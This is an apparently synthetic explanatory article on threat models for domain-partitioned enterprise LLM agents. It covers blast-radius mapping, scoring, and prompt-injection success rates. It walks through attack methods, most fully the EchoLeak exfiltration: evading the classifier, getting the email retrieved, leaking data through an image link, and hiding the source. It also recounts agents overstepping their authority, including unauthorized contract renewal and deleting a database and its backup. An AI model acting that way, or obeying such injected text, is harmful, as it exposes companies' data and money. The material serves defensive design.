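# Threat models for domain-partitioned LLM agent systems

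## Enterprise agents, domains and attackers

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that connects the model to tools, such as a payroll system, a mailbox or a customer database, and carries out the calls that the model proposes. Companies that run many agents often divide them by business area, with one agent for human resources (HR) and others for finance, IT and customer support. Each area is a domain with its own data, tools and rules, and a domain agent has tools and credentials for only one domain. A threat model for such a system is a written account of what the company has to protect, who or what could do harm, and which parts of the system the designers assume they can trust.

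"Domain-partitioned" is a convenient but nonstandard name for this arrangement. Liu, Rotta and colleagues (2025) describe "domain agents" that work under a coordinator in *Designing Multi-Agent Intelligence*, a Microsoft guide. They argue for the split partly on security grounds. A single agent that serves every line of business needs access to financial, medical and personal records at once, which breaks the rule of least privilege, that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires.

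In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) found that 40 percent of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22 percent. Systems of several cooperating agents are rarer. CIO Dive reports that only 15 percent of organizations in a Deloitte survey had scaled one. The share among all companies is presumably lower, because Deloitte's 501 American respondents all came from organizations that were already at least piloting agents. Companies plan larger systems than they have deployed. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) cite their employer SAP's aim of coordinating more than 200 specialized agents. They tested orchestration on 200 mock agents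 in seven domains, including finance, HR, procurement and customer support, and caution that these agents are a research simulation, not an inventory of a production system.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, often called the harness, assembles a context: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of the work so far. The model reads the context and produces either an answer or a proposed tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. Only other software can execute the call. It does so if the rules allow, then adds the result to the context for the model to read on the next pass. The most common version of this loop is called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting".

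*SafetyDrift* (2026) represents a run of the loop as a trace τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T), where each a is an action, each o is the observation it returns, and T is the number of steps, typically between 2 and 25 in the paper's experiments.

*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built to analyze the carbon intensity of share portfolios. A portfolio manager asked it which of four holdings drove the total. The model requested a list of emission metrics, the definition of one of them, the figure for each company, and then the figure for the whole portfolio before it wrote an answer. The run took 27 exchanges between components. Other questions took from 5 to 41 exchanges, and the shortest run was for a question about share prices, which the agent declined because it had no data to answer it. The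 component that decides to request an action cannot perform it. A separate tool runtime authorizes and executes the call, and the agent loop treats the result as untrusted input.

That last rule is hard to enforce because the model reads everything as one sequence of text. A database driver can send a command and a customer's input separately, so that the input never becomes part of the command. An LLM has no separate channel for data. The harness can label one passage as the operator's and another as a supplier's invoice, but the labels are part of the same sequence, and the model has only learned a tendency to respect them. If the invoice's notes field contains an instruction, nothing in the mechanism guarantees that the model will treat it as data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns security teams that retrieved documents and tool responses may shape behavior as directly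 as a user's instructions do.

A chatbot has the same weakness, but the damage usually ends at a bad answer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists how an agent differs. It holds delegated authority, so a harmful output can become an email, a bank transaction or a shell command. It keeps state, such as memories and half-finished plans, from one step to the next. It also reads web pages, tickets and PDFs that strangers may have written.

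### The parts of a partitioned system

Suppose an employee tells the company's assistant that she is about to go on parental leave. The request goes first to the orchestrator, the agent or program that splits it into subtasks and assigns them. The HR agent records the leave, the finance agent adjusts her pay, and the IT agent suspends her remote access. The orchestrator finds the right agents through a registry, a directory of the agents and what each can do. Each domain agent has tools, credentials those tools use to log in to business systems, a store of documents it can search, and often a memory that persists between tasks. Liu and colleagues also include a shared conversation history, which lets the system look like one assistant to the user.

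Text moves between these parts constantly. In the planning system that Dhanyamraju and colleagues tested, the orchestrator reads short summaries of all registered agents and loads full descriptions only for the ones it picks. Before each call, a small model writes the next agent's prompt from the task and the earlier results. A sentence that the HR agent copied out of a document can therefore turn up in the finance agent's instructions, even though the HR agent has no finance tools. Permissions spread over several enterprise agents can also add up. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats how they combine across security domains as a design-time question, which checks on individual agents do not settle. Working out how far a compromised agent can get by such routes requires a separate calculation, the mapping of reach.

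The partition is the division of tools, data, credentials and memory among the agents. Some systems give every agent the same service account and tools, and separate the agents by prompt alone. For example, a prompt tells the model that it is the HR assistant and must leave payments to finance. In other systems, the HR agent's credential opens only HR systems, and the payment tool is not registered with that agent. The two kinds of system look identical from the outside in ordinary use, but they respond differently if the HR agent's model produces a well-formed request to pay a supplier. The payment goes through if only prompts separate the agents, but fails if the HR agent has neither the tool nor the credential to make it.

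Yu and colleagues likewise treat a separation of responsibilities as only logical until credentials, privileges and failure domains are separate too. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) applies this idea to tenants, the different customers who share one service. Its design removes the tenant's identifier from the tool's parameters, so that no text the model produces can select a tenant, and takes the scope from a credential that the model cannot alter. An attacker who manipulates the model therefore cannot change whose data the call can reach. The paper does not oppose filters that try to detect injected instructions, but a filter misses some, and the remaining risk is proportional to its miss rate.

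Separate credentials limit which systems an agent can reach, but an agent with access only to the finance system can still pay the wrong supplier. Keeping keys away from the agent does not remove this risk. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that agent code completed an authenticated call by naming a connector, without ever holding a reusable key. The result comes from one product in the authors' own tenant, and the paper lists least privilege, action authorization and human approval among the remaining risks. Prompts can guide the model in its job, but they should not be counted as containment. A threat model can rely only on partitions enforced by software outside the model.

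### What a threat model contains

A threat model identifies the assets, which are the data and powers worth protecting. It states what an attacker can do, such as send an email, publish a tool, or log in as an employee. It lists the trusted components, which are assumed to behave correctly. It sets goals, which are statements that should stay true even during an attack, such as "no salary record leaves HR without a person's approval". It also lists exclusions, which are dangers left for someone else to handle or for later.

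*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives a worked example of a threat model. The assets are the systems that a company's departments use, including source code, issue tracking, customer records, the analytics warehouse, chat and email. The attacker is a misaligned model or a compromised agent, meaning one whose next actions someone else can choose or strongly influence. The attacker may try to invoke any tool the agent currently holds. Attacks in scope include indirect prompt injection, poisoned tool output and malicious tool definitions. The paper assumes that the orchestrator, the service that hands out credentials, and a classifier that identifies the type of task can be trusted. It excludes tasks whose scope gradually expands.

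The trusted components deserve the closest reading. The classifier in that example is itself an LLM, and the paper concedes that trusting it is a stronger assumption than trusting deterministic software. The orchestrator is deterministic, but many partitioned systems instead use an LLM orchestrator that reads every domain agent's output. A team that copied this threat model for such a system would be assuming that its most exposed component is safe. Excluding gradual change is also a limitation, because some of the harm in these systems arises that way.

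OpenAI advises security teams to keep using established methods such as STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of threat types, and to think of the agent as both a service and an actor inside the company. It says a useful threat model traces a path from low-trust input to a consequential action and identifies the independent boundary that limits the effect. The model should also assign each effect an owner and list the changes that should trigger a new review.

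### Who attacks, and the case where nobody does

Anyone can send a company an invoice, a job application or a support ticket without having an account, and an agent will probably read it. Outside attackers usually cannot see what the agent does next. Customer support is the exception because the agent replies, so an attacker can study each reply and reword the next message.

A hostile tool supplier has more direct access to an agent than someone who sends it an invoice. Agents often get their tools from third parties, and a tool's description is in the context whenever the tool is available, while an invoice enters the context only if the agent opens it. The supplier also controls what the tool returns and what it does with the arguments it receives. Approving a tool at the start offers limited protection. OpenAI notes that a read-only connector may gain the ability to write after an update.

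An attacker may be an employee who already has a login. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that serves all of an organization's developers using the company's credentials. A developer without access to a repository asks for its contents, and the assistant, which does have access, fetches them. Security engineers call such an assistant a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone can steer into using authority they lack. The employee may be malicious or just curious about a colleague's pay. The same scenario covers an outsider who has stolen an employee's account, which is one reason to define attackers by their abilities rather than their job titles. The paper analyzes a design, so it doesn't report how often this happens.

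An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent discovers that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoicing can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody authorized the agent to sign contracts. An employee would recognize the new commitment and ask, and conventional software would stop because it has no rule for the case. The agent may instead infer that renewal supports its task and attempt the payment.

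### The four threats

The threats below can violate confidentiality or integrity. Confidentiality fails when someone learns information they have no right to, and integrity fails when records or actions differ from what authorized people intended.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the agent reads the text in content it encounters while working. In *GreyZone* (2026), the injected text is in parts of the agent's environment that the attacker controls, such as messages, documents and tool responses. Injection can damage both confidentiality and integrity, since the attacker may want the agent to reveal a record or change one.

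Malicious tool invocation is a harmful tool call. Either someone has misled the agent into misusing a legitimate tool, or the tool is hostile and does something other than what is in its description. This threat also puts both properties at risk. It overlaps with injection, which is a common way to mislead the agent, but a hostile tool can copy the data it receives without any injection.

Membership inference means working out from a system's answers whether a given record is in its training data, document store or memory. If an HR agent's replies show that the store holds a disciplinary file on a named person, that alone breaches confidentiality, even if the attacker never sees the file. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, describes a similar leak in research data, where a statistic computed over a small group reveals facts about its members.

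Silent action drift occurs when an agent starts responding to the same kind of request with different actions, without raising an error or breaking an access rule. For example, a finance agent might spend months comparing each supplier's bank details with the vendor record before scheduling a payment, then stop after a model update or a new entry in its memory. Every call it makes is still permitted. Drift mainly harms integrity, but an agent that starts copying an extra recipient on its emails would also harm confidentiality.

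The label "silent action drift" is not standard either, and related terms mean different things. *DriftGuard* (2026), which deals with the effects of an agent's memory, has the closest term, "action drift", meaning a discrepancy in the choice of tool, in its arguments or in how the calls fit together. *SafetyDrift* uses "safety drift" for a run in which each step looks safe but the whole is not, as when an agent reads a document that contains credentials and then sends an email. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses "constraint drift" for rules that lose their force as the work proceeds, for instance when a ban on deleting files outside one area survives in memory only as an instruction to clean up. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) concerns whether agents stay within their authorized bounds over many tool calls, whereas a silently drifting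 agent, by definition, never leaves them. A detection rate or frequency from any of these papers therefore applies to silent action drift only to the extent that the behavior it measured overlaps with silent action drift.

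## Mapping what a compromised agent can reach

The blast radius of a compromised agent is everything it can read, change or send before a new authorization decision stops it. A team can work this out without knowing how the compromise will happen, because a poisoned invoice and a hostile tool give the attacker use of the same credentials.

A compromised agent's direct reach is what it can do with its own tools and credentials. Its influenced reach also includes what it can get other agents to do through messages, memory or shared files. Partitioning reduces direct reach almost by definition, so a team that measures only direct reach will usually get a reassuring result.

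The procedure is to list each agent's capabilities, mark where untrusted content enters, draw the links between agents, and follow those links to see which tools and data they lead to.

### Capabilities, entry points and links

The list should cover effective capabilities, meaning what the agent's process can do, regardless of the job its prompt describes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, includes credentials, file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints, delegated tokens and any service that will act on the agent's behalf. She discusses an agent that deleted a production database and then its backup. Both accepted the same credential, although the architecture diagram showed them as separate. The case is one practitioner's own account, so it is evidence that this failure can happen, but not of how often it does.

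An agent that cannot delete a backup directly may still be able to take on an administrator's role, edit an access policy, or fetch a stored password that opens the backup system. The team therefore has to check what further credentials the agent could obtain with each credential, and repeat the check until it finds no new ones. The team also has to trace network routes, because an agent with a command shell and open internet access can send data to any address, even if none of its named tools sends anything.

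Delegated tokens are harder to list because they change with the user. Many systems pass the user's own access to the domain agent, which then acts for that person. According to *CAPMAS* (2026), if every narrow agent gets a user's full privileges, a mistake in any one of them can expose the whole set of services. But an agent confined to its own service account may be unable to finish the job, as *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out. *CAPMAS* allows only the privileges that every participant in the chain holds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that agent systems often don't explicitly narrow privileges, so an agent asked only to summarize something may inherit the right to edit it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proves that if software outside the model computes each handoff, authority can only narrow along the chain.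 Without that software, the map should show what the agent can reach when its most privileged plausible user invokes it.

The team records who can write to each entry point and how often the agent reads it. Entry points include customer emails, supplier invoices and web pages, as well as database fields, which are easier to overlook. For example, a finance agent that never opens an email may still read a notes field that the support agent filled in from a customer's email.

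The next step is to map the links between agents. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance from an open-source foundation for financial firms, recommends a matrix of which types of agent may communicate, along with separate service accounts and memory for each type. The matrix is a good start, but it leaves out shared stores. If the support agent can write to memory that the finance agent reads, support has a link to finance even if they never exchange messages. Replies are also links, because the agent that asked the question reads the answer.

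A test in *EAIR* (2026) shows how far direct and influenced reach can differ. An employee assistant can look up only a public directory, so to complete its task it must ask a specialist agent in HR, finance or security. The specialist's tool returns a person's full record, and the specialist replies to the assistant in free text. The assistant's direct reach is therefore the directory, but its influenced reach could be the whole record. The simulated employee never asks for private data, and four fields in each record carry unique markers so that leaks are easy to detect. The test varies several conditions, including whether the request includes the employee's identity and whether the specialist's tool restricts individual fields.

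Being able to send messages does not by itself give an agent authority to approve actions or request their execution. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) draws separate graphs of which agents can message which, who can approve a protected action, and who can request its execution. In its reimbursement example, a relay agent can forward a claim that someone approved a payment, but it cannot sign the approval or trigger the payment. If the payment tool checks the signature itself, a false claim of approval will not trigger a payment. If the tool checks only the finance agent's credential, and the finance agent trusts the messages it receives, anyone who can message that agent can in effect approve payments.

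### Following the links

Let D(a) be the set of tools, records and outside destinations that agent a can use directly. Draw an arrow from a to b if text or data from a can steer b's tool calls. Let R(a) contain a itself and every agent that can be reached from a by following arrows. The influenced reach of a is then

I(a) = ⋃ D(b), taken over every b in R(a).

The team starts with the compromised agent, adds every agent it can steer, then every agent those can steer, and stops when a round adds no new agents. In an example from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a user asks a text-message agent to read a new message, which contains an instruction to have the settings agent remove an app. The message agent cannot remove apps, but it forwards the request to the settings agent, which can, so this one connection extends the message agent's reach to the phone's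 settings.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) applies the same calculation to a bank's inventory of agents. In a simulation of 17 agents, the failure of a trading agent blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or through others, and left the other ten running. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that this result follows from their blocking rule, so the simulation is no evidence about how readily real agents pass on bad instructions. Their method requires a graph without loops, so they unroll any loop into time-stamped copies of its agents. Finding what an agent can reach doesn't require unrolling, because the search can skip agents it has already visited.

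A map understates what an agent can reach if an arrow is missing, and overstates it if an arrow is one that no attacker could exploit. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the overstatement on five open-source software-engineering agents. Its tool builds a graph from the code, finds paths from outside inputs to dangerous operations, and then tries each path on the running agent with its defences in place. It generated an average of 14 paths per agent and confirmed 63 percent of them, for a total of 44 vulnerabilities. The remaining paths may be safe, or the tool may have failed to find the right attack. For planning, it is wiser to keep an arrow on the map until an enforcement point, meaning software outside the model that allows or refuses each call, has been shown to block it.

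### A four-domain example

The following example is an invented company with four domain agents, which share no tools or records and at first have no links between them. The last two columns assume that an attacker has compromised exactly one agent, and that it is the support agent 70 percent of the time.

| Agent | Tools | Records | Chance that it is the compromised agent | Contribution to mean reach |
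|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Support | 6 | 40,000 | 70% | 28,000 |
| HR | 5 | 1,200 | 10% | 120 |
| Finance | 7 | 9,000 | 10% | 900 |
| IT | 6 | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
| Total | 24 | 53,200 | 100% | 29,320 |

A single undivided agent would reach all 24 tools and 53,200 records. A compromised HR agent reaches 5 tools and 1,200 records, or about 2 percent of the records. HR is the smallest domain, so this comparison is the most favorable one for partitioning.

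A fairer summary weights each agent's reach by the probability that it is the compromised one. If all four agents are equally likely to be compromised, the mean is 53,200 ÷ 4 = 13,300 records. Any division of the records among four equally likely agents gives this mean, even if the split is uneven, and dividing them among eight would halve it. Adding partitions therefore seems to be the way to reduce exposure.

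The chances are unlikely to be equal, though, because support reads messages from the public, while the HR agent mostly reads what employees and applicants send. If p is the chance that support is the compromised agent, and the other three agents share the remaining probability equally, the mean is 40,000p + 4,400(1 − p) records. With the 70 percent assumption, the mean rises to 29,320 records, more than double the mean under equal chances, with no change in permissions. Each additional ten percentage points adds 3,560 records.

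Adding partitions helps little if the agent that reads strangers' messages can still reach the largest store of records. Suppose the company splits HR, finance and IT in half, which gives it seven agents instead of four. If each half has half the records and half the chance of compromise, the mean falls from 29,320 to 28,660, or about 2 percent. Suppose instead that the company keeps four agents, but software outside the model matches each ticket to its customer and lets support open only that customer's record. Support's contribution drops from 28,000 records to less than one per ticket, and the mean falls to about 1,321.

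The weights are guesses, and an attacker who finds support well defended may turn to finance, so a team should try several values of p and see whether its priorities change. It should also consider the worst case, which is 40,000 records under every weighting.

### When the agents can talk

If support can ask finance for refunds and the finance agent acts on free text, a compromised support agent can ask for much more than a refund. The map then needs an arrow from support to finance. Support's influenced reach becomes 13 tools and 49,000 records, while its direct reach is still 6 tools and 40,000 records. Someone reviewing only support's credentials would find nothing wrong. If finance also replies in free text, the map needs a second arrow from finance to support, and a compromised finance agent has the same influenced reach of 49,000 records.

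The company could replace the conversation with a single typed call that takes the order and the amount and returns only whether the refund succeeded. The payment system rejects refunds above 200 euros and accepts at most 50 calls a day. A compromised support agent can then add at most 200 × 50 = 10,000 euros a day in losses, and it gains no access to finance's records or other tools.

That ceiling holds only if the payment system counts calls across all of support's conversations. If it allows 50 calls per conversation, an attacker can exceed the ceiling by opening more conversations. OpenAI likewise advises companies to enforce payment thresholds at the payment action itself. Because the limit is daily, a fraud that nobody notices for a week could cost 70,000 euros.

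The orchestrator can undo the benefit of partitioning. Some designs give it every domain's credentials to hand out as needed, so an attacker who compromises it can reach all 24 tools and 53,200 records. The attacker may not need to target it separately. If the orchestrator is a language model that reads support's replies, there is an arrow from support to the orchestrator, and support's influenced reach also includes all 24 tools. Taking the credentials away does not solve the problem if every domain agent still obeys the orchestrator's free-text orders, because support can then influence the same tools through those agents.

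### What record counts miss

Ranking agents by how many records they can reach makes 40,000 order histories look worse than 1,200 personnel files, even though the personnel files may include medical notes and disciplinary findings. It also ignores what agents can do. The IT agent in the example reaches only 3,000 records, but if one of its tools resets passwords, it may be able to gain access to every other domain. Actions also differ in how easily they can be undone, from drafting an email, which can be discarded, to deleting a file that has no backup.

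Outgoing channels matter as much as the data an agent can read. An agent that can read salaries is more dangerous if it can also send them to outside addresses, and some of the channels for doing so are easy to miss. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested a defence that removed dangerous tools, including the email tool, from an office assistant running GPT-4o mini. The measured attack success rate fell from 40 percent to zero, but in one run the agent delivered the attacker's content by inviting an outside address to a calendar event. The benchmark counted that run as a successful defence because it only checked for an email.

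OpenAI distinguishes three quantities. The reachable surface is all the data, actions and destinations available to the agent. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something else must make an independent decision. For example, an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies may have a wide reachable surface. Requiring approval before it sends anything limits one effect, but cannot undo a read or stop the data from leaving through another permitted channel.

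### Published ways of scoring impact

Most published scores combine some version of scope, sensitivity and reversibility, but only some include likelihood. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) approximates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and the blast radius. The probability is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps before a review. If h is 0.1 percent, 100 steps give a 9.5 percent chance of at least one harmful action and 200 steps give 18.1 percent. This is slightly less than double, although the paper describes the growth as faster than proportional. The weak point is h, because harmful actions are rare and attackers try to make past rates a poor guide.

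*SoK*, a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), scores an action by the confidentiality of the data, how hard the action is to undo, and its scope, which can be the set of resources reachable in a permission graph. The score leaves out likelihood. A company deciding which agent to fix first needs some estimate of likelihood, as the support example shows. But a score without it is better for setting limits on what an agent may do without approval, because those limits shouldn't loosen just because nobody has attacked the agent yet.

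Narayanan and Nagaraj limit how much the number of tools can raise an agent's score. They weight each tool from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible write such as a wire transfer, and cap the total at 20. The agent's score is 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × (tool total), with impact running from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. An indexing agent with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2 out of a possible 38, in the lowest tier, whereas simple addition would give it 32 and place it near the top. This correction makes sense for a bank worried about bad trades but works less well for privacy. The suggested impact for an agent that only retrieves information is 1, so an HR agent with five read-only tools and full autonomy would score 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 4, even if it could read every personnel file. Its owner would have to override the suggested impact.

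Owiredu-Ashley's scale has a similar gap. It grades an agent's worst completed action from L0, for no harm, to L6, for a chain of escalating harmful actions. An irreversible action that affects only the user is L3, one that reaches another party is L4, and one that grants new access is L5. The scale can distinguish test runs that a plain success rate would treat as equal. But tools that only read stay at L0, so the score may not reflect an attack that ends with the agent showing a salary to the wrong colleague.

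Some scores measure something narrower than their names suggest. The "compositional blast radius" in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* measures how far apart two actions lie in the company's hierarchy of resources, weighted by sensitivity. It can flag an agent that combines HR data with a finance tool. But the score is zero for reading and deleting the same payroll table, because both actions concern the same resource. The paper states that the score does not measure how severe an operation is.

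Muruaga uses scores to limit what an agent can reach as a session proceeds. Each resource gets a value between 0 and 1, and each session gets a budget that its actions use up. An agent can reach a resource only if its permissions cover the resource and the resource's value fits within the remaining budget. If a session has spent 0.7 of a budget of 1, the agent can't reach a resource valued at 0.4, even if its permissions cover it. How well the limit works depends on the values, which someone at the company has to assign before deployment.

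General-purpose scales are easier to explain to people outside the security team. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) adapts guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, into high, medium and low impact levels. The high level covers large-scale data theft and unauthorized commands across agents, so most of the example company's failures would fall into it. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) rates the add-on skills that agents install by data sensitivity, irreversibility and the number of users or systems affected. It also uses CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, so a company can compare the results with its other vulnerabilities.

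A map of reach is more useful if it rates each dimension of harm separately instead of giving a single total. *AURA-Eval* (2026) separates the intensity of harm, its scale (the number of people or systems affected), the sensitivity of the target and the permanence of the effect. Leaking a password to a thousand people has the same intensity as leaking it to one, but a larger scale. Permanently deleting harmless temporary files rates high on permanence and low on sensitivity. The example company could record these four ratings for each tool, note whether the tool can send anything outside, and rank its agents by the worst effect each can complete without another decision. The HR agent might then rank well above where its 1,200 records alone would place it.

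## Judging exposure to prompt injection

A finance agent that processes supplier invoices has to read text written by strangers, because the invoices contain the amount, the due date and the account to pay. An instruction hidden in an invoice has to get through several steps before it can cause harm, and a company can judge its exposure by asking what would stop the instruction at each step.

### From a received document to an unauthorized call

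Suppose an employee asks the finance agent to summarize the week's invoices. One is from an attacker, who has written a request in the notes field to send the supplier list to an outside address for an audit. The mail system accepts the invoice because it contains no malware. When the agent opens it, the harness adds the text to the context, labeled as a tool result, after the standing instructions and the employee's request.

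The model then generates its next step from the whole sequence. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the lack of privilege isolation at this point, which lets injected text reduce the weight of the operator's instructions. If that happens, the model proposes an email with the supplier list attached. The harness confirms that the agent has an email tool and that its credentials cover the list, then sends the message. The agent returns to the invoices, and the employee gets an accurate summary.

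*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) formalizes the same sequence. At step t the agent draws an action Aₜ from π(· | Hₜ), where Hₜ is the context so far and π is the model's way of turning a context into an action. The attacker cannot alter π or the employee's request, but can plant text in a tool result. That text changes the next context from Hₜ₊₁ to H′ₜ₊₁, and the model then produces a different action.

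A domain agent's exposure depends partly on whether the attack needs a tool that the employee's task does not. An attack that needs an extra tool, which He and colleagues call a control-flow attack, fails if the agent lacks that tool. For example, an attacker cannot get a finance agent to email the supplier list if the agent cannot send email. In a data-flow attack, the agent makes a call that the task requires but fills in the attacker's values, for instance by paying a genuine invoice into the wrong account. Removing tools does not help there, because an agent that pays invoices needs the payment tool.

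### EchoLeak

The best-documented enterprise case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal sites and Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security extracted data from Copilot by sending one email. The attack worked when the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question, even if they had not opened the email or clicked on anything.

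Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Copilot also would retrieve the email only if it seemed relevant to the user's question, so they wrote a long email with sections on common HR topics, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. That way, many questions would bring up some part of the email that contained the instructions.

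The instructions were to take the most sensitive information in the context and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot could not send email, so the data had to leave through the answer. Microsoft's filter removed outside links from answers but missed one of the standard ways of writing them. A link still needs a click, so the researchers switched to an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Teams service that fetches any address it receives, which delivered the data to the attacker. The instructions were also to leave the email out of the answer, which hid the source from the victim.

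*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the discovery to January 2025 and Microsoft's server-side fix to May. The advisory followed on June 11. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the flaw and customers don't need to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The details of the patch are less certain. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude external messages from some contexts. These changes close the route the researchers used, but Copilot's model still reads instructions and data in one sequence.

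EchoLeak shows what an attacker could have done, but Microsoft knows of no exploitation against customers. Its severity is also disputed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records a score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

A list of Copilot's tools would not have shown how data could leave, because the browser sent it while displaying an answer. In a blog post, Willison treats the case as another example of a dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a channel to the outside. A company can quickly check each domain agent for these three conditions. If all are present, it should assume that an attacker could use an injection to steal any data the agent can read.

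### Success rates in 2026

Many papers on defences still report scores from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks from 2024. These scores are now mostly of historical interest because they come from tests of older models, often with a fixed set of attack templates. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers searched automatically for effective wording, but defences and benchmarks were still tested mainly on handwritten templates.

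More recent figures come from system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results for several models on a benchmark of indirect injection. The security firm Gray Swan runs the benchmark, but the figures come from a card published by Anthropic, whose model ranked first. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds a result for browser agents from the same card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own results, and VentureBeat reports how an earlier Anthropic model did with different tools and safeguards.

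| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
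| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

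Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded within 200 attempts when it operated a graphical interface. A company with several domain agents therefore cannot apply one attack success rate to HR, finance and support. For each agent, it needs a test with similar tools, similar documents and the same safeguards.

Safeguards around the model can greatly reduce its exposure to prompt injection, but some make almost no difference. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker, who designs attacks with knowledge of the defence, 100 attempts in each environment. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0 percent for the model alone, 7.6 percent with the old safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones.

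Even with no successful attacks in the 129 browser scenarios, the true success rate in similar scenarios could be as high as about 2.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, assuming the scenarios were a random sample. Some claims don't include a rate. For example, OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging but gives a company no number for calculating its exposure.

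Academic tests can produce much higher numbers because they count different things. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 600 adversarial tasks and found failure rates from 9.0 to 44.2 percent without extra protective prompts. The tasks include direct injection and attacks on memory, and a model fails if its answer goes along with the attacker's aim, even if it calls no tool.

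The probability that a company will suffer a breach also depends on how many attacks it receives and what a successful attack can reach, so none of these figures can be read as that probability.

### Why a low rate per attempt is not safety

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker can send 200 support tickets with little effort. If each has a 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At 0.2 percent per attempt, the chance is still 33 percent. Keeping it below 1 percent over 200 attempts would require a success rate of about 0.005 percent per attempt, or one in 20,000.

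Published figures show that real attempts are not independent. The formula predicts that Opus 4.8, at 0.5 percent per attempt, would fall to 7.2 percent of attackers within 15 attempts, but the measured figure is 5.5 percent. The gap widens with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7 percent for one attempt. For ten attempts it gives 33.6 percent, where independence would imply about 38 percent, and for 100 it gives 63 percent, where independence would imply about 99 percent.

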